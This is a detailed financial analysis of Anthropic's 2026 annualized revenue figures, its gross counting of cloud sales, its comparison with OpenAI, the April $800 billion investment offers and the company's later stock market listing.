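Anthropic cautions that the figure is not a forecast and that holidays can affect it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) says the figure comes from internal data that nobody outside the company has verified.

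The April announcement didn't include a formula for annualized revenue. In late May, Willison (2026) linked to a leaked description of one, so Anthropic had a set method by then and probably used something similar in April.

Press reports often call the figure annual recurring revenue (ARR), a term from software subscriptions. The term doesn't suit Anthropic well, because about four fifths of the company's revenue is metered usage, and many of those customers haven't committed to keep buying.

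### Why was it twice the revenue for 2025?

Anthropic ended 2025 at about $9 billion annualized, but its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion. A gap of this size is normal for a company growing so quickly. If a company's revenue is $1 billion in January and grows 15% a month, it reaches $4.65 billion in December, or about $56 billion annualized, but totals only $29 billion for the year. The annualized figure is almost twice the yearly one, as it was at Anthropic.

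Most of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came late in the year. According to the totals that Rijo took from the filings, revenue was $376 million in the first quarter, $787 million in the second, $1.38 billion in the third and $2.04 billion in the fourth. Four times the fourth quarter's revenue is $8.2 billion. Growth during the quarter can explain the rest of the $9 billion, because December's revenue was higher than October's.

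### From $9 billion to $81 billion

| Date | Annualized revenue | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Anthropic's announcement of 6 April |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Announcement of a funding round |
| March | $19 billion | Press reports |
| 6 April | Over $30 billion | Announcement of the Google and Broadcom deal |
| May | Over $47 billion | Announcement of a funding round |
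| July | Over $65 billion | Company update |
| 30 September | About $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation |
| 31 October | About $81 billion | Second amendment to the prospectus |

The March figure has the weakest support. Willison's list of the revenue figures in Anthropic's announcements includes $14 billion in February and $30 billion in April, but no figure for March.

Annualized revenue grew fastest between those two announcements, more than doubling in 53 days. From July to the end of October, it rose by about a quarter.

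Until the autumn, Anthropic could choose when to publish a figure, and usually did so when it announced a funding round or a large contract. The $81 billion figure is different because it comes from a prospectus, where a company can be liable to investors for false statements. It is also tied to a fixed date, the end of the month before the filing.

### Do the accounts support the April figure?

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average annualized rate over those three months:

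| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue times four | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion | 48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | 132% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | 47% |

Anthropic said its annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the start of the first quarter and over $30 billion six days after the quarter ended. The midpoint is $19.5 billion, close to the $18.9 billion in the accounts.

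The midpoint is the right comparison only if revenue rose by the same dollar amount each day. If it rose by the same percentage each day, the average would be $17.4 billion. Including February's $14 billion as an intermediate point gives an average of about $17 billion. The actual figure was higher than both estimates, so there is no sign in the accounts that Anthropic exaggerated.

To average $18.9 billion, annualized revenue would have had to grow from $9 billion to about $29 billion by the end of March if it rose by a steady dollar amount, or to about $34 billion if it rose by a steady percentage. Anthropic's $30 billion figure is within that range.

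The second quarter is a better test of whether April's figure was a temporary peak. If sales had stayed at $30 billion a year, the quarter would have brought in $7.5 billion. It brought in $11.56 billion, an annual rate of $46.2 billion, close to the $47 billion Anthropic reported for May, the middle month.

These checks can't confirm the exact figure for early April, because a rate a few billion dollars higher or lower would fit the same quarterly totals. The 2026 quarterly figures also come from interim statements, which Rijo notes are unaudited. And Anthropic counts cloud sales the same way in its accounts as in the annualized figure, so the accounts can't show whether that method is right.

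### Who gets to count a cloud sale?

Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $15. Anthropic uses gross counting, so it records $100 of revenue and a $15 expense. Under net counting, it would record $85 of revenue and no expense. Anthropic has $85 left to cover its other costs either way, but its reported revenue from the sale is 18% higher under gross counting.

OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. A $100 sale through a partner can therefore add more to Anthropic's revenue than to OpenAI's, even if both companies keep the same amount.

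Under accounting rules, a seller is either a principal, which provides the product and counts the full price as revenue, or an agent, which arranges a sale for someone else and counts only its commission. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal.

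Anthropic's case for being the principal looks strongest on Microsoft's cloud, where Anthropic runs the model and Microsoft mainly handles billing and access. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the model and bills the customer, which makes Amazon look more like the principal. But the model is still Anthropic's product, and Anthropic's name is on the Bedrock charges.

McKenna said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the arguments they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, called accounting "more of an art than a science".

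According to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the prospectus established that Anthropic books cloud sales gross, so its revenue is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

### Was the figure $8 billion too high?

In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's annualized revenue was overstated by about $8 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That would reduce the $30 billion to $22 billion, which Gizmodo pointed out would put Anthropic just behind OpenAI, at about $24 billion. Dresser objected in part that Anthropic was "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google.

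Outsiders couldn't check the claim at the time. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observed that private companies' methods are so opaque that their annualized figures are easy to attack.

Later information makes an $8 billion deduction look much too high. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would reduce its revenue by 6% to 10%. On $30 billion, that is $1.8 billion to $3 billion, which leaves $27 billion to $28.2 billion. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that nearly half of revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud companies, so those companies would be keeping roughly 12% to 20% of each sale they handled. Even if every sale had gone through a cloud company that kept 20%, the deduction would have been only $6 billion.

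For Dresser's figure to be right with half of sales going through clouds, the cloud companies would have had to keep more than half the price of those sales. The Axios source is anonymous and may want Anthropic to look good, but the cloud companies' actual share would have to be almost three times the top of the source's range. Dresser may have had other objections that account for part of the $8 billion.

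As Anthropic enforces its rules, it may also lose some of the revenue it has been earning. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some experts blame much of this on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of requests and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic's annualized figures can include revenue from such customers too.

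### Had Anthropic overtaken OpenAI?

By annualized revenue, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by early April, but OpenAI had still earned more over the first quarter and the previous year:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $5.7 billion |
| Annualized revenue, April | Over $30 billion | About $24 billion |
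| The same, with Anthropic's cloud sales counted net | $27 billion to $28 billion | About $24 billion |
| Annualized revenue, later in 2026 | Over $65 billion | On track to exceed $40 billion |

OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from a leaked financial statement that the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its first-quarter revenue figure comes from a report by The Information, which Augment Pulse cites.

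Anthropic had probably been ahead for only two or three weeks. A straight line between its February and April figures passes OpenAI's $24 billion in mid-March, or about ten days later if subtracting the cloud companies' share lowers Anthropic's figures by 10%. Even with the harshest deductions, 10% for that share and another 7% for customers who broke the rules, Anthropic's April figure is about $25 billion, which is still higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure has no deduction for customers who break its rules, though it presumably has some.

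In December 2025, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic passing OpenAI's revenue a year later was "maybe even the most likely" outcome. Anthropic passed OpenAI in annualized revenue about four months after he said this.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI soon became too large to be explained by accounting differences. Axios calculated that if Anthropic's $65 billion were counted net, it would still exceed OpenAI's $40 billion by $19 billion to $21 billion.

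Anthropic was almost certainly ahead in actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026, too. It had $33.2 billion, or $29.9 billion after a 10% deduction for net counting. OpenAI had $5.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would have needed to average $48 billion annualized from April to September to match the lower figure. It was at about half that in April, and according to its later update, it was on track to pass only $40 billion.

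### Where did the growth come from?

Futurum Group attributes the rise from $9 billion to $47 billion mainly to large companies and Claude Code. Figures on customer spending support the role of large companies. When Anthropic (2026) announced the $30 billion, it said the number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled since February, to more than 1,000. The increase included both new customers and existing ones whose spending had passed $1 million. Annualized revenue had also roughly doubled.

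By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had brought in at least $10 million. In April, Anthropic had counted any customer spending at a rate of $1 million a year, which is an easier test for a customer that has only recently started using Claude heavily. The true increase since April is therefore larger than the difference between the two counts.

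According to Sacra, customers that each spent at least $100,000 accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74%, of revenue over those twelve months. They averaged about $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from around 40 million smaller customers, who averaged about $230.

Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That was $8.3 billion, an average of almost $1.7 billion each. But the rest of the business was growing faster. The top five supplied about 21% of third-quarter revenue, down from about 29% in the first half if they were the same five companies throughout.

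Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers, as a group, spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times as high as a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers over the same period, those who were already buying Claude in summer 2025 supplied almost three quarters of that revenue.

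You would expect this if agents were driving the growth, because they use so many tokens that a company's spending can rise ninefold without a ninefold increase in staff using Claude. But Anthropic's split between metered usage and subscriptions doesn't separate Claude Code from other products, so the evidence for Claude Code's contribution is less direct than the evidence for that of large companies.

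Large companies may have room to spend more. Fried reports that half of the 500 biggest American companies by revenue pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter.

#### How much was due to Opus 4.7?

Opus 4.7 came out too late to contribute to the $30 billion. It could have contributed to the $47 billion in May, partly because its tokenizer increased many customers' bills, but the tokenizer's effect was too small to explain most of the growth. Even if all metered usage (about $24 billion annualized in early April) had moved to Opus 4.7 at once and cost 17% more, the average increase in Jellyfish's study of Claude Code users, that would have added only about $4 billion of the $17 billion in growth. The real effect must have been smaller, since many customers used other models.

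According to Cape Fear Advisors, models released in the six months to the end of September earned over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Those models include Opus 4.7, but also Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and customers had probably moved much of their work to the newer models by then. The 80% also doesn't measure how much growth the new models caused, because older Claude models would have earned much of that revenue if Anthropic had released nothing new.

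### Why did growth slow in the third quarter?

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second. Percentage growth usually slows as a company's revenue grows, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that this was the first quarter on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the previous quarter.

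Growth slowed more sharply during the summer than the 47% increase implies. In July, Anthropic's annualized revenue was already more than $65 billion, or $16.25 billion a quarter. If sales had stayed at that level all quarter, revenue would have been 41% higher than in the second quarter, so most of the third quarter's increase came from growth that had already happened by July. If Ehsan's calculation is right, annualized revenue rose only from about $65 billion in July to $71 billion by the end of September.

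Lower prices explain only a little of this. By Nolan's figures, adding back the roughly $600 million lost to price cuts and discounts raises growth from 47% to 52%, assuming customers would have used just as much at the higher prices.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality. People disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Fable also had problems with customer data retention. These problems could explain a loss of business to OpenAI, but dislike of Opus 4.7 alone can't have been decisive, because the model was on sale for most of the second quarter, when revenue grew fastest.

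Mowshowitz also mentions claims that summer holidays reduce usage. That may have lowered the July and August figures, but the $71 billion for 30 September would be based on usage from 3 September onwards, when most people were back at work and a summer lull should have been largely over.

In October, annualized revenue rose by about $10 billion, or 14%. Mowshowitz had predicted that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter. The timing fits the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September better than the end of the holidays, though the new model's lower price meant that customers had to use more of it to produce the same revenue. Ehsan warns that a single strong month can quickly push up a figure based on 28 days of usage.

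Anthropic expects growth in its annualized revenue to slow, possibly sharply. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the next year would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and $193 billion if Anthropic matches the slowest growth rate that Cape Fear measured from the prospectus. Sales at October's rate would total $81 billion over a year with no further growth.

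## What were the $800 billion offers, and was the price reasonable?

In April 2026, Anthropic had not accepted the offers, which valued it at $800 billion, or about 27 times its annualized revenue. That multiple was the same as in the February funding round and lower than OpenAI's, so the price was reasonable by the standards of that spring. But on one analyst's assumptions, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about tenfold by 2030 to justify it.

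### The reports of 14 and 15 April

Bloomberg Law's unnamed sources said Anthropic had so far resisted the offers. It was unclear whether the company would accept the investors' terms or whether any round would happen at $800 billion.

Business Insider had a similar story, summarised by the news site The American Bazaar, that venture capital firms had made multiple offers at $800 billion in recent weeks. It may rely on the same sources as the first report, so it adds less confirmation than it seems to. People who talk to the press about offers may also benefit from a high figure, especially if they already own shares.

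Still, the offers were very probably real. Six weeks later, Anthropic completed a round at a higher price, which would be hard to explain if investors had shown no interest near $800 billion in April.

Neither account names the bidders or gives the amount they wanted to invest. It is also unclear whether $800 billion was a pre-money or post-money valuation, though this matters little. If investors had put in $30 billion, as they did in February, a pre-money valuation of $800 billion would have meant $830 billion post-money, less than 4% more.

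### Offers, completed rounds and private share trades

An offer comes before a funding round is completed. An investor typically proposes a valuation, an amount and some conditions, and most of the proposal isn't binding. If the company is interested, the investor studies its accounts and contracts, and may then lower the price or withdraw. The company issues new shares and investors pay for them only when the round is completed, so a bidder risks very little by naming a high figure. Investors put $30 billion of new cash into Anthropic at its $380 billion valuation in February, but nobody had put in money at the $800 billion valuation.

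Private share trades provide another measure of Anthropic's value. Employees and early investors in a private company can sometimes sell their shares to other investors, and the company gets none of the money. Caplight, a marketplace for such shares, valued Anthropic at $688 billion in mid-April, according to The American Bazaar. That was up 75% in three months, which implies a value of about $393 billion in January, close to the valuation in the February round.

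A valuation based on private trades is the price per share in those trades multiplied by the company's total number of shares. If one share in a thousand changes hands, the price reflects what a small group of buyers would pay for a small stake, not what investors would pay for $30 billion of stock at once. Private buyers may also get less information and weaker rights than investors in a new round, which tends to lower the price.

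For these reasons, the $112 billion gap between Caplight's figure and the offers isn't good evidence that the bidders were overpaying. Caplight's figure does suggest that the February price was out of date by April, and that investors beyond the few firms making offers wanted the shares.

### Why did Anthropic wait?

The press mostly guessed at why Anthropic turned the offers down. The Next Web speculated that it expected a higher price or wanted better terms before a stock market listing. Business Insider pointed out that popular start-ups often get unsolicited offers and reject them, so Anthropic may not have needed a special reason to refuse.

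Anthropic had raised $30 billion only two months earlier, so it probably didn't urgently need cash. Its revenue had also more than doubled since then. A company in that position has a good reason to wait, because at a higher valuation it can raise the same amount by selling a smaller share of itself.

In its May round, Anthropic sold new shares for $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which gave the new investors 6.7% of the company. At $800 billion post-money, the same $65 billion would have bought 8.1%. Anthropic gained the difference, which was worth about $13 billion at the May price.

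Waiting was risky, though. If sales had stalled or investors had lost interest in AI, Anthropic might have had to raise money for its computing contracts at a lower valuation.

### From $900 billion to the stock market

The round Anthropic announced in late May valued the company at $900 billion before the new investment and $965 billion after it, which fits Bloomberg Law's report of talks in late April at more than $900 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* names the lead investors as Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer Investment Group, Greenoaks Capital and Sequoia Capital. The round took Anthropic's valuation past that of OpenAI, which had reported in March that it was heading towards $852 billion after raising $122 billion.

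Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June. By August, six of its investors had told the Financial Times that they expected it to list in October at a valuation of $2 trillion or more, according to *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (Dina, 2026). But Anthropic had not set a target, even privately, and these investors stood to gain if others came to expect the same.

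On 10 November, Anthropic said that it and some existing shareholders would sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The top of that range valued the company at about $1.4 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes stock options and restricted shares, or close to $1 trillion without them. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, called the price range a climbdown because the guidance to investors six weeks earlier had been close to $2 trillion. Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique thought it was a sales tactic, since a low asking price lets investors bid it up.

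Investors bid the share price up to a final $83. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, reports a sale of about 980 million shares for roughly $81 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic had also arranged to sell shares privately to a group of companies that included Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. That sale brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026).

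Anthropic's shares first traded on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at $97.17. At the closing price, the 980 million shares would have raised almost $14 billion more, so Anthropic and the other sellers seemed to have sold too cheaply.

Within days, that was much less clear. The shares fell 8.5% on 20 November as investors sold AI stocks in general (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). They closed below $83 as late as 25 November, then rose for six trading days in a row and reached $121.04 on 3 December (MarketWatch, 2026, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*). The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported that they gained more than another 4% on 4 December,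 which puts the price at about $126 or slightly higher.

### Did the price rise faster than revenue?

Between February and April, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 114%, close to the 111% increase from its February post-money valuation to the $800 billion offers. If the $800 billion was a pre-money figure, it should be compared with February's pre-money valuation of $350 billion. The ratio of valuation to annualized revenue then rose from 25 to 27, which is still a small change.

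The table gives multiples of annualized revenue:

| Date | Price | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Completed round, post-money | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Mid-April | Private share trades on Caplight | $688 billion | $30 billion | 23 |
| Mid-April | Offers | About $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| Late May | Completed round, post-money | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
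| August | Some investors' hopes for the listing | $2 trillion | $65 billion | 31 |
| 18 November | Listing at $83, basic | $1.08 trillion | $81 billion | 13 |
| 18 November | Listing at $83, fully diluted | $1.49 trillion | $81 billion | 18 |
| 19 November | First close at $97.17, basic | $1.27 trillion | $81 billion | 16 |
| 19 November | First close at $97.17, fully diluted | $1.74 trillion | $81 billion | 22 |
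| 3 December | Close at $121.04, basic | $1.58 trillion | $81 billion | 20 |
| 3 December | Close at $121.04, fully diluted | $2.17 trillion | $81 billion | 27 |

The basic valuations for November assume about 13 billion shares, the number implied by MarketWatch's $1.58 trillion market value. The fully diluted valuations assume about 18 billion, the number implied by a value of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share. Valuations in private rounds usually include options, so the fully diluted rows are probably the better comparison with the February, April and May figures.

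The August multiple uses the revenue rate for July. Dina got a multiple of 43 by dividing $2 trillion by May's $47 billion, the last figure the company had given. The choice of date matters a lot for a company growing this fast. The December rows also use older revenue, from the end of October, so the true multiples were lower if sales grew in November.

Investors who bought at the listing paid a lower multiple of revenue than the April bidders had offered, even on the fully diluted share count. The multiple was also lower in the May round. By waiting until then, Anthropic got a valuation 21% above the April offers, but its revenue was 57% higher. At April's multiple, the May round would have valued Anthropic at about $1.25 trillion.

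Investors may have been less cautious in April than in February, even though the multiple was about the same. Someone who pays 27 times run-rate revenue is counting on years of growth, and a company with $30 billion of revenue on that basis has to find far more new business to double than one with $14 billion. The April offers were also about 90 times Anthropic's actual revenue for the twelve months to March 2026, which was about $8.9 billion. Free Press Journal used yearly sales in November when it said investors were worried about a valuation of roughly 40 times sales.

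### The case for $800 billion

Growth is the main argument for a high multiple, because a price that looks extreme at first can look ordinary within a year if the company grows quickly enough. A buyer at $800 billion would have paid 27 times annualized revenue in April, but the same price was 17 times annualized revenue in May and less than ten times in October.

One investor told the Financial Times in August that a company growing 800% a year should be worth at least 30 times its revenue, which would make Anthropic "a $3 trillion company". At that multiple, a $3 trillion valuation requires revenue of $100 billion, about what investors expected by the end of 2026. Thirty times the $47 billion in revenue that Anthropic had last disclosed is $1.4 trillion, close to its fully diluted value when it listed.

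Comparisons with other companies also made the April price look moderate. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $24 billion that month, so its $852 billion valuation was more than 35 times revenue. In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, puts the data company Databricks at 24.8 times revenue. Dina cites the Financial Times' figure of about 55 times revenue for listed companies that investors see as winners from AI, such as Palantir and Nebius.

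These comparisons show that Anthropic wasn't unusually expensive for an AI company, but not that AI companies in general were worth their prices. Palantir and Nebius are also at the expensive end of the market.

Anthropic's customers were another reason for optimism. Rolfes rated its revenue the highest in quality among five leading AI companies, because most of it came from businesses, including many that spent over $1 million a year. Rolfes also estimated that Claude had 54% of the market for AI programming in large companies. Claude Code is harder to replace than a chatbot because programmers build it into the systems that test and release their software.

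Rolfes was far too cautious in assuming that existing customers were spending 1.4 times as much as a year earlier. The prospectus later put the figure at about nine times. But customers can also leave, as CodeRabbit's switch to OpenAI showed.

Some people were enthusiastic without naming a price. At an AI conference in April, Jared Quincy Davis, chief executive of the AI cloud company Mithril, said Anthropic was "crushing it", and Tunguz called Mythos "a huge deal". Their comments help explain why investors were making offers, but give little basis for judging whether $800 billion was too much.

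### The case against

The most detailed argument for caution also comes from Rolfes, who worked backwards from the May valuation of $965 billion to the business Anthropic would need in 2030. The calculation uses free cash flow, the cash a company has left after its running costs and investments. Rolfes assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year and that free cash flow grows by 3% a year in the long run. A company is then worth about 11 times its yearly free cash flow, because 1 / (0.12 − 0.03) is about 11.1. An investor who has to wait four years for that value, and wants 12% a year over that time, would pay about seven times the 2030 free cash flow today.

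Rolfes concludes that a $965 billion valuation requires free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. If Anthropic keeps 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, it needs revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. No software company of Anthropic's size has grown that fast for four years.

By the same reasoning, the amounts are all 17% lower at the $800 billion valuation in the April offers, so Anthropic would need about $290 billion to $370 billion of revenue in 2030. That is roughly ten to twelve times the April rate, or growth of nearly 80% a year. By the end of October, the rate had reached $81 billion, and Anthropic would need to grow 3.5 to 4.6 times from there, or around 40% a year.

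Rolfes also estimated what Anthropic was worth under different assumptions:

| Case | Margin after computing costs | Revenue in 2030 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Under 35% | $150 billion to $200 billion | $180 billion to $290 billion |
| Base | 40% to 50% | $250 billion to $350 billion | $550 billion to $875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400 billion to $500 billion | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion |

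The April price is near the top of the base-case range, and the May price is above it. Rolfes made these estimates in June, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was already $47 billion, so an equally careful analyst would probably have made lower estimates in April.

Margins have since been close to the base case. Anthropic's margin after computing costs was 52% in the second quarter, above the 44% Rolfes expected. Rolfes called the third quarter the real test, because Anthropic would start paying SpaceX the full price for its data centre in July. The margin that quarter was 42%, just above the 40% Rolfes considered necessary to support a $965 billion valuation.

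Anthropic's computing commitments make weaker-than-expected sales more dangerous, because the company must pay much of the money regardless. Most of these contracts came after the April offers, but the Google and Broadcom deal was already public. In June, Rolfes worried that SpaceX could end its contract with Anthropic, and estimated that replacing that capacity quickly would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

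Rivals could take customers or force prices down. Rolfes expected any benchmark lead to lose half its value in six to twelve months, and noted that Meta and DeepSeek were narrowing the gap with models that anyone can download. Since then, competition has clearly affected Anthropic's prices, but it hasn't stopped the company growing. OpenAI's annualized revenue, by contrast, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target, according to National Business Daily.

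News of OpenAI's weak sales came out on 4 December and helped push Nvidia's shares down nearly 8%, while Anthropic's rose. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic was winning OpenAI's customers, but the weak sales could also mean that the whole market is smaller than they hoped. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes a wider worry about whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres.

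The objection that Anthropic counts cloud sales gross is weaker. Rolfes suggested that on a net basis, and without sales connected to Amazon and Google, Anthropic's $47 billion might shrink to between $25 billion and $35 billion, which would raise the May multiple to between 28 and 39. But removing only the cloud companies' share of sales would reduce revenue by 6% to 10%, according to a source who spoke to Axios. That would raise the April multiple from 27 to between 28 and 30, still well below OpenAI's.

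The dispute with the Pentagon was a risk investors couldn't easily quantify. In February, President Donald Trump ordered all US government agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a public clash with Amodei over the use of AI in warfare. Anthropic sued, and the case was before two federal courts when the May round closed. In August, Dina put the US government first among the risks to a $2 trillion listing.

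The dispute had little visible effect on sales, since annualized revenue more than doubled between February and April. In a longer conflict, Anthropic could still lose government work, and companies that depend on military contracts could be deterred from using its products. That risk remains because a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web.

Other sceptics accept that Anthropic is a good company and object only to the price. Before the listing, Varun Datta, founder of the investment firm Truth Ventures, told Reuters that Anthropic could become exceptionally successful but that "much of that success is already reflected in the price". He was talking about a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but the same objection applied to $800 billion in April, when Anthropic's revenue was less than half as large.

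### Does the later price prove the April bidders right?

Investors in April had to value Anthropic across a range of possible outcomes, so its later listing at almost twice the April valuation doesn't prove that $800 billion was cheap. The midpoints of Rolfes' three cases were $235 billion (bear), about $710 billion (base) and $1.4 trillion (bull). An investor who thought the three cases equally likely would have valued Anthropic at about $780 billion, slightly less than the offers. One who gave the bear case a 40% chance, the base case 40% and the bull case 20% would have valued it at about $660 billion and considered $800 billion too high.

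Anthropic's later success doesn't show which of those investors had the better odds. Someone who pays $6 for a coin toss that returns $10 or nothing has overpaid, even if they win.

Much of the later price also reflects sales that nobody could have been sure of in April. By the end of October, annualized revenue was 2.7 times the April figure, while the fully diluted valuation at the listing was only 1.9 times the April offers. If revenue had stayed at $30 billion, Anthropic would have been worth about $550 billion at the listing's multiple of 18 times revenue, and probably less, because investors pay lower multiples for companies that have stopped growing.

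The valuation also rose by more than an April investor's stake would have, because part of the increase was cash from later investors, who received new shares in return. A stake bought at $800 billion post-money would have gained 12.5% by the May round, when the pre-money valuation was $900 billion, and roughly another 42% from May to the listing, after subtracting the money raised in November. The total gain at $83 a share is about 60%, compared with 86% for the valuation. That is still an excellent return for seven months, if the investor had been able to get it.

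The stock market's valuation is also far from settled. Between 25 November and 4 December, Anthropic's shares rose by more than half, adding about $800 billion to its fully diluted value, as much as the whole company was supposedly worth in April. Nothing Anthropic announced about its sales in those days explains a rise of that size. Some of the demand may have come from traders anticipating the company's entry into the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, when funds that track the index will have to buy the stock whatever its price.
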